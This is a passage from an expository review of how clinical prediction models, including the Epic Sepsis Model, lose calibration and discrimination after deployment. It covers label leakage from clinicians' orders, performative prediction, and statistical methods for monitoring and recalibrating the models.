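Kopanitsa concludes that calibration decays earlier and more consistently than discrimination. In the first six months, System A's calibration slope fell by 0.13 and its AUROC by only 0.01. These figures support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because the two measures are on different scales and the same loss of information moves the slope much further. For a rare outcome, if the predicted log-odds follow a normal distribution and keep the same spread, a drop in slope from 1 to 0.88 lowers an AUROC of 0.82 to only about 0.79, and a drop to 0.71 lowers it to about 0.74.

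Systems A, B and C lost less AUROC than this rule implies. System A ended at 0.78 instead of the implied 0.74, so its predictions must have become more spread out as well as less informative, which is a loss of calibration on top of the loss of discrimination. System D lost more AUROC than its slope implies.

Another way to put the two measures on a common scale is to divide each change by its standard error. The published intervals give these approximate values for the change between validation and the first six months:

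| System | Fall in AUROC, in standard errors | Fall in slope, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| D | 2.1 | 1.7 |

A fall of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the slope clearly fell first in Systems A and B. System C is borderline, and in System D the AUROC fell more clearly. These values may overstate the certainty for Systems A and B, because the average patient contributed 12 to 16 predictions that were not independent.

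The timing raises a further doubt, because the first comparison is between validation data and live data, where Ötles and colleagues found a gap that had little to do with time. Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with the early period set to the first three, six and nine months, and the average fall in slope was 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14. These figures fit a sudden drop of about 0.05 at launch, followed by a decline of 0.02 a month. If the slope had declined steadily from launch, the nine-month figure would be three times the three-month one. The falls in AUROC, at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, fit a steady decline with no initial drop.

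These averages are too coarse to be conclusive, but they suggest that calibration appears to fail first partly because the models were never quite as well calibrated on live data as in validation. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* describes a similar case, in which the model was miscalibrated in its first five months of live use. A correction based on those months improved its calibration in the next five.

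Using the models may also have changed the outcomes, since calibration slope fell most for Systems A and B, the only two that prompted staff to act.

The study is also limited because it covers only four systems at a single organisation and has a single author. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted. Kopanitsa also left out any system that the organisation had retrained or adjusted during the period, so the results describe only unmaintained models. The rates of decay may not apply elsewhere.

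### Other models followed over time

Earlier studies mostly found the same pattern. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE's performance over 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also kept an AUROC of around 0.75 from 2003 to 2012 while increasingly overestimating risk. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of time and place.

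Williams and colleagues trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the original data, but its ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.047. When they added up the predicted risks to forecast daily bed demand, the average error grew from almost nothing to 7.4 beds. The Brier score still improved from 0.129 to 0.119, so even a proper score can hide a loss of calibration when discrimination improves. Nobody acted on these predictions, so responses to alerts could not have caused the loss of calibration.

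*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, published in August 2026, tested a 2016 model of severe tooth loss on US survey data up to 2024. The AUROC slipped from 0.864 to 0.850, while actual cases fell from about 101% of the predicted number to 79%.

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) evaluated a score built on 2015 data. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. Correcting the intercept alone usually restored good calibration, so this case was closer to the sepsis example, in which everyone's risk shifts together, than to System A.

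There are also clear exceptions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a model's AUROC fell over five years from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men, while its calibration got only slightly worse. AUROC probably fell because the people at highest risk had their events early and left the group, and those who remained were more alike and harder to rank. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, models of heart disease and stroke lost both discrimination and calibration as the data got further from their starting point.

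Some models barely decay. Ma and colleagues cite a suicide-risk model that kept its discrimination and calibration across about 13.1 million later visits. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a readmission model whose calibration showed no significant trend for two and a half years. They also tracked a suicide-risk model. The number of patients staff would need to screen to find one true case rose from 19 to 136 after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but it was still 22 in the original group.

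Loss of calibration doesn't always affect care. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested six models on later records from two German hospitals. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models but not for the kidney injury models, and no model's AUROC changed significantly. Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, also didn't change significantly at the thresholds that mattered to doctors.

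These studies support a weaker claim than Kopanitsa's. Calibration often decays while the AUROC still looks good, so a stable AUROC is poor evidence that predicted risks are still right, but neither measure reliably fails first. Many researchers would miss the decay because they don't check calibration. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, appraised 80 studies of antibiotic resistance models. All 80 reported discrimination, but only 23% assessed calibration.

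## Sepsis alerts: when acting on a prediction changes its measured accuracy

A hospital installs a sepsis alert so that doctors will act on it, but their actions also change the records later used to judge whether the alert was right. One of the most closely studied examples is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and doctors see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

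Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found only 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at a threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group they could have helped most.

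Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify cases and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

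### Scores that follow the doctors' suspicion

A score can look accurate just by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, for 45 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that gives a high score to every patient with a culture order and a low score to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.90. Doctors learn nothing from it, because the high score appears only after they have ordered the test. If a tester uses only the scores from before the orders, every patient has the same low score and the AUROC is 0.5.

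Researchers call this label leakage. The first version of the Epic model was susceptible to it because its inputs included antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay, first using all the scores, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before the first sign that a doctor suspected it. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test for suspected sepsis).

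| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before doctors showed suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A precision of 5% is about what a hospital would get by raising alerts at random, since 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis. Using only scores from before patients met the criteria did not remove the leakage, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases doctors had already placed at least one of these orders by then. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

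Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because the model also has less data early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders before doctors showed suspicion, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier with less data, then only about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from its reliance on doctors' actions. The method may also slightly understate the Epic model's accuracy. Patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis could accumulate scores until they went home, which gave them more chances to receive a high score and could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

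### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016 that combines suspected infection with failing organs. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the company said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model.

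*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Both studies repeated the test with scores from before doctors acted.

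| Study | Version | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 (before a lactate order) |

The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicion, although its inputs still include medication and procedures. The four-system study is the better evidence for this. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop when they kept only scores from before a blood culture or antibiotics, but that result was almost guaranteed because they set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic, so their main analysis already used only scores from before those actions. In the lactate analysis, which is a fairer test, the AUROC fell by 0.14. Some of that fall may come from a change in which patients the analysis included, since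 a measure of precision rose at the same time.

Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision in the four systems was 13% to 26%. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases from the study.

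The way researchers combine a patient's scores can also make the model look better than it would to a doctor on the ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently, without local training, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When they used one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, which many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because early false alarms could silence the alerts that would have come just before sepsis.

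In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. The evidence supports switching but does not yet show that either version saves lives.

### Alerts that create their own evidence

Live alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts doctors to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient will count as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted.

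Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, which took place while the alerts were live. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, though all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The steady rate is some evidence against the problem, but extra false cases could have offset real ones that early treatment prevented. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts are stronger evidence because no doctor saw the scores. The AUROCs per stay there were 0.89 and 0.86, within the range from the four live systems, so the new version's good results probably don't come from alerts creating their own cases.

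### Useful alerts that look wrong

A model can also look less accurate because its alerts lead to effective treatment. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 40 of the other 900. Doctors treat all the flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of the 60 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
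| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 60% | 43% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The model is the same in both columns, and 30 patients are better off in the second. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy scores would conclude that the model had gotten worse and might turn it off. If the treatment worked perfectly, the model's precision would be zero and it would look useless.

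Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. They changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and had prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, though the model itself had not changed.

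Retraining can turn this measurement error into an actual fault. Only 30% of patients like the 100 deteriorated in the new records, so a model retrained on them will give such patients a risk of 30%. If the hospital raises alerts at 50%, it will no longer flag them. Doctors who relied on the alerts will stop treating these patients, and 60 in every 100 will again deteriorate. Davis and colleagues warn that updating a model on data that its own success has changed can remove useful signals. Routine recalibration carries the same risk.

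### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people use a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution stays the same whichever model is used.

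A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. In symbols, θ* is stable if

θ* minimises, over all θ, the average loss of θ on data from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data therefore leaves it unchanged. In the last example, no stable prediction exists for the 100 patients. If the model predicts a 60% risk, the patients are treated and their measured risk is 30%. If it predicts a 30% risk, they are not treated and their measured risk is 60%. Each retraining would therefore switch the alerts off or back on.

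A more gradual response can settle down. Suppose doctors treat a share p of these patients equal to their predicted risk. The measured risk is then

0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × p) = 0.6 − 0.3 × p

Starting from 60%, repeated retraining gives 42%, then 47%, then settles at about 46%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved.

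At the stable point the predictions are calibrated, because the model gives patients a 46% risk and 46% of them deteriorate. Their risk without treatment is still 60%, and treating all 100 would leave only 30 to deteriorate. A stable model may not have the lowest possible prediction error either, because a different model would lead to different treatment and therefore to different data. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest error after deployment. That guarantee is useful for forecasting, but a model could also reach a very low error by leading doctors to withhold treatment from people who then die as predicted.

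### Accurate predictions that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this could happen with radiotherapy for patients at the end stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to keep it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

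A model's AUROC can improve even when acting on its predictions harms patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 of whom survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 50 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. When everyone is treated, the model's AUROC for survival is 0.60. If the hospital then uses the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUROC rises to 0.70, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

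Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, even if it was highly accurate on past data. Their results assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under those assumptions, someone who knows the old policy can tell harm from benefit by whether the AUROC rises or falls. If doctors start to treat high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, the AUROC falls when the model helps and rises when it does harm. Sepsis care doesn't fit this rule neatly because doctors already treat many of the patients an alert would flag.

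A calibration check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But if the hospital responded by recalibrating the prediction to 30%, the model would be accurate and the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. If the same predictions are right before and after the policy changes, the change has not affected patients' chances.

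### Scoring only the predictions made before anyone acts

The easiest remedy is to discard every score produced after doctors had acted, as Kamran and colleagues did. A hospital can do this with its existing records, and the check should identify a model whose scores merely reflect doctors' suspicions.

However, orders are an imperfect guide to what doctors think. Some doctors order a lactate test as a routine precaution, while others suspect sepsis for an hour before they order anything. The start of sepsis is an even worse cut-off. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before that point would be counted as early but could come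 four hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

Discarding scores recorded after clinicians acted corrects for leakage, but it doesn't change the recorded outcomes. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, its score came before the treatment and is kept, so the alert is still counted as a false alarm.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

Another approach is to estimate what would have happened if the model had not been there. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for precision:

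precision without the model = measured precision − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example with 1,000 patients, the alerts lowered the rate of deterioration from 10% to 7%, an effect of −0.03, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The corrected precision is 0.30 + 0.03 / 0.10, or 60%, which matches the true precision. The method worked well in the paper's simulations, including some in which another new test also changed how doctors treated patients.

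The model's effect is hard to determine. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how many patients received the treatment before and after deployment, and from how well the treatment works in those patients. If a hospital believed that the alerts had prevented 15 cases instead of 30, it would calculate the precision as 45%. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look harmful. Analysts can adjust for the differences they have recorded, but no test can prove they have recorded all the important ones. The method also assumes that each patient receives a single prediction and that doctors respond only to alerts. The Epic model updates its score many times a day, so the correction does not yet apply to it.

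Simply adding treatment to the model's inputs does not reliably solve the problem. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary prediction model will often assign a higher predicted risk to patients because they have just received antibiotics.

### Withholding some alerts at random

Randomly withholding alerts avoids most of these assumptions. The model still scores every patient, but the hospital hides a random selection of the alerts and compares those patients with the ones whose alerts it showed. If it hid the alerts for 100 patients like those in the example, and doctors did not treat them for other reasons, about 60 would deteriorate. The hospital could then estimate the model's precision to within about 10 percentage points. The comparison would also show how much the alerts help, because only about 30 in every 100 patients whose alerts were shown would deteriorate.

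But about 30 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated only because the hospital hid their alerts. Hiding alerts is harder to defend the more useful the model is, and a monitoring programme would have to keep doing it for as long as the model was in use. Ansari and colleagues raise the same ethical concern about withholding alerts that have become part of standard care. The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether an alert helps, as with the first Epic model. Hospitals could have withheld some of its alerts at launch with little reason to think they were depriving patients of a benefit.

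Running a new model silently before launch, as Dutta and colleagues did, is easier to justify because nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had. But a silent run can't detect changes that come after launch, and it can be impractical when the new model is replacing another. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study already relied on sepsis alerts, and the researchers didn't think it was feasible to silence both versions at once.

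A hospital could reduce the harm by hiding only alerts that barely reach the threshold, where treatment probably helps least, but it would then learn little about the patients with the highest scores. Seeing many alerts may also make doctors watch more closely for sepsis in all patients. Outcomes for patients whose alerts were hidden would then differ less from the others', and the comparison would understate the alerts' benefit.

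### Measuring what happens to patients

Hospitals can also measure whether patients recover more often, rather than whether the predictions were right. This is closest to what they want to know, but a change in deaths is hard to attribute to a model. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the hospital introduced an alert based on the first Epic model. The study used billing codes to find cases, and the hospital was also making a wider effort to improve sepsis care, which may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If a hospital has 20 deaths among 100 sepsis patients, and then begins to diagnose another 100 people who would have recovered anyway, its death rate falls from 20% to 10% even though the same number of people die.

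Comparing randomly chosen groups over the same period avoids this problem, provided the researchers count outcomes in everyone, not just diagnosed patients. Such trials are rare. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, notes that many AI early warning systems have had no effect on deaths, and that some may lengthen stays in intensive care.

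A disappointing result is also hard to interpret. If deaths don't fall, the predictions may be poor, doctors may be ignoring good alerts, or no treatment may work well enough. A hospital therefore needs to record whether doctors saw each alert and what they did next. Even a good trial measures a model's effect only with the doctors, treatments and patients of its time, and a hospital can't run a new trial every month to check whether the model still helps.

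## How to keep measuring a system after deployment

Since a hospital can't repeat a trial every month, it has to rely on cheaper measurements in between and keep checking that they still mean something. Lifecycle-aware measurement plans for this over a system's whole life, in six steps:

1. State the target property, the metric that stands for it and the assumptions that connect them.
2. Run the system silently on live data before anyone acts on its output.
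3. Monitor the metric after launch, with an alarm threshold chosen in advance.
4. When an alarm turns out to be real, make the smallest update that fixes the fault.
5. Retest after every change to the model or to anything around it.
6. Retire a metric when it no longer gives information about the target.

There is some evidence for most of these steps, but little about how the whole procedure works in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

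The first step is to write down the target, the metric, and the assumptions that link them. For a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, the target might be that staff review deteriorating patients in time, and the metric might be calibration near 10% predicted risk, the threshold at which staff act. The metric is a good proxy only if inputs arrive on time, staff record the outcome as they did before, and the alerts don't change the outcome much. Each assumption needs its own check. Telemetry shows whether inputs arrive on time, a review of sampled records shows whether staff still record the outcome the same way, and randomly withholding alerts can show how much they change the outcome.

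The hospital should also decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. Davis and colleagues (2022) point out that licences may forbid hospitals from recalibrating a commercial model, so pausing it may be the only option.

### Silent trials

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial at Stanford Health Care of 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. Each model ran when a clinician signed the order for the test. The researchers had trained and tested the models on stored records from 2015 to 2021, and they ran the trial from 11 January to 15 February 2023.

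All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data. The average fall was about 0.05. These are some of the results:

| Test result predicted | AUROC, stored records | AUROC, live |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Part of the gap may be due to drift, since at least a year passed between the stored records and the trial. Corbin and colleagues also suggest two causes unrelated to time. Some data that seemed available in the stored records were missing when the live model ran, and the researchers could not match every item in the research database to its equivalent in the live one. A silent trial can also expose a badly chosen test population, such as one that leaves out patients for a reason nobody could have known when the model made its prediction.

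The computing cost less than $300, but the staff who set it up cost far more. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final launch decision on the silent results. That seems right when the two sets of figures disagree, because the live data are closer to the conditions of use.

Language models show a similar gap. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads clinical notes to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On stored notes, the agent detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, the agent scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The trial scores also cover judgements about the cause of a side effect and how certain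 the clinician was, but the agent had scored at least 0.92 on those judgements on stored notes, so including them probably doesn't explain the drop.

### How soon a monitor can raise an alarm

After launch, the simplest check on calibration compares the number of events with the number the model predicted. Take a model that makes 1,000 predictions a week with an average risk of 7%, so that staff should expect 70 events. Then something changes, and the true number falls to 80% of that, or 56 a week. If every patient's risk is close to 7%, chance alone gives the weekly count a standard error of

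√(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 8.1

A shortfall of 14 events in one week is therefore only 1.7 standard errors, which is not remarkable. Over n weeks the shortfall grows in proportion to n, but the standard error grows only with √n:

shortfall in standard errors = 14 × n / (8.1 × √n) ≈ 1.7 × √n

After three weeks, the expected shortfall is 42 events. This is about three standard errors, a common threshold for an alarm. If outcome labels take two weeks to arrive, the alarm comes at about week five. By then the hospital has made 5,000 predictions, and 2,000 of them have no label yet.

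Because the count varies by chance, the shortfall has about a 50% chance of being past the threshold at week five and about an 84% chance by week seven. Detecting a 20% shortfall this way takes about 210 expected events, so a smaller hospital that makes 100 predictions a week would need 30 weeks of data.

The calculation also assumes that the count starts when the change does. If the hospital adds up everything since launch and the change comes after 50 good weeks, the expected shortfall takes about 14 weeks from the change to reach three standard errors, because the good weeks dilute it. For this reason, *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) recommends restarting the count every month or quarter.

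Measurement takes even longer when events cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests on public roads. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have. Once the analysis allowed for this, the apparent improvement in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from no change. With that much clustering, the hospital would need six weeks of data instead of three.

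### False alarms

Lowering the threshold to two standard errors would usually trigger the alarm after two weeks of data instead of three. But a sound model deviates that far by chance in about 4.6% of checks, compared with 0.27% for three standard errors. Over 52 independent checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 91% with the lower threshold and 13% with the higher one. Getting the warning a week earlier is rarely worth that many false alarms, unless a delay could lead to deaths and alarms take little effort to investigate.

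Repeated checks usually share data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent checks. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, ten checks at a 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Dividing the 5% among the ten checks lowered it to 3%.

Other methods let people check after every case. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes one that limits false alarms no matter how often people check, but takes longer to detect a change. It caught 96.2% of one weak kind of drift, after an average delay of 1,919 cases. It also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to look at the data before acting on an alarm.

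With enough patients, a monitor will detect statistically significant changes that are too small to affect anyone's care, such as a fall from 7% to 6.9%. A monitor that tracks only the ratio of observed to expected events can also miss important errors, because the ratio can stay at 1 while the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. Davis and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to pay most attention to errors near the risks at which doctors make decisions. They also note that fewer events than predicted may mean that care has improved.

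### What can be measured without outcome labels

Label delay can make a monitor useless. Banks learn about most card fraud within days, but insurers may wait years for the outcome of a claim. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a mental health model whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm based on precision lagged by several days when labels arrived a week late, and never went off when they arrived a month late. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, which left almost no time for the month-late labels to arrive. Monitors that used only the inputs and predictions gave no reliable warning.

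Signals like these appear immediately, and they can reveal broken data feeds, missing inputs, a new mix of patients or a jump in the number of alerts. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, after which staff temporarily switched it off. The change was visible without outcome labels, but staff would have needed labels to know how accurate the alerts still were.

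Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself. Importance weighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Imagine a model that was right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If older patients now make up 80% of the total, the estimate is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

That estimate is correct as long as accuracy within each age group hasn't changed. If a new treatment has lowered accuracy for older patients to 60%, the true figure is 66%, but the estimate stays at 74%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the same inputs still imply the same risk, and that researchers have mainly studied cases where they already know what kind of change occurred.

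Confidence-based estimation calculates expected accuracy from the model's own probabilities, without waiting for labels. But it assumes the model is calibrated, which is what the hospital wants to check. In the monitoring example, it would estimate 70 events a week, the sum of the predicted probabilities, and miss the fall to 56. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are typically too optimistic when the link between inputs and outcomes changes.

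More unlabeled data alone can't guarantee that a deployed system is still reliable. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this formally for systems that output a set of possible labels. Two situations can have the same inputs but different outcomes, and a method that uses only the inputs can't distinguish them. Guarantees without labels for the new data require an assumption that connects it to the old data, for example that only the mix of inputs has changed.

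An independent model can provide some outside information about a deployed model's performance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then estimates performance from how well the deployed model agrees with the combination. This method improved on earlier estimators across a range of datasets. The method will still miss errors that both models make.

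### Alarms about changes that do no harm

Label-free monitors can also be too sensitive. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested such monitors on two public models that read chest X-rays, altering the images in 30 ways, such as adding blur or changing the contrast. A monitor of the models' internal representations (the numbers a model computes before its final step) raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a monitor of the models' outputs did so in 52%.

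The researchers then ran six tests in which they changed the representations in a way that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six, and the output monitor in none. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. The representation signals predicted this no better than always guessing the average loss, though one of them was the best predictor of AUROC loss.

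The changes were artificial, and neither model met the study's minimum standard of accuracy on the images. The six tests still provide convincing evidence about the representation monitor, because the models' outputs had stayed the same. For a hospital, an alarm from such a monitor is a reason to collect some labels quickly, but not to retrain.

### Intercept, slope, then retraining

Updates range from changing one number to building a new model. In the order in which *Learning from drops* sets them out, they are:

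- **Intercept:** new log-odds = a + old log-odds. This moves everyone's risk in the same direction.
- **Intercept and slope:** new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds. This also corrects risks that are too extreme or too timid.
- **Retraining:** estimate the effect of every input again, and perhaps add new inputs.

An intercept of about −0.24 would correct the total for the model that predicted 70 events when 56 happened, if most patients' risks are near 7%. It would lower a predicted 7% to 5.6% and a predicted 20% to 16.5%. Neither of the simpler updates changes the order of the patients if the slope is positive, so neither can improve the AUROC. Retraining can, but it requires estimating many more numbers from the same data.

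Ma and colleagues measured how much data each kind of update needs, using their adolescent suicide attempt score. About 10% of the students reported an attempt, so a sample of 250 contained about 25 who had. Refitting the score on 250 students lowered its AUROC by about 0.04 and worsened its Brier score. Changing only the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. With 1,000 students, the intercept correction met the study's standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 it did so in at least 92%. The researchers updated and tested the score on students from different sampling units. Using the same units for both would have made the updates look better than they were.

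### Whether updating helps

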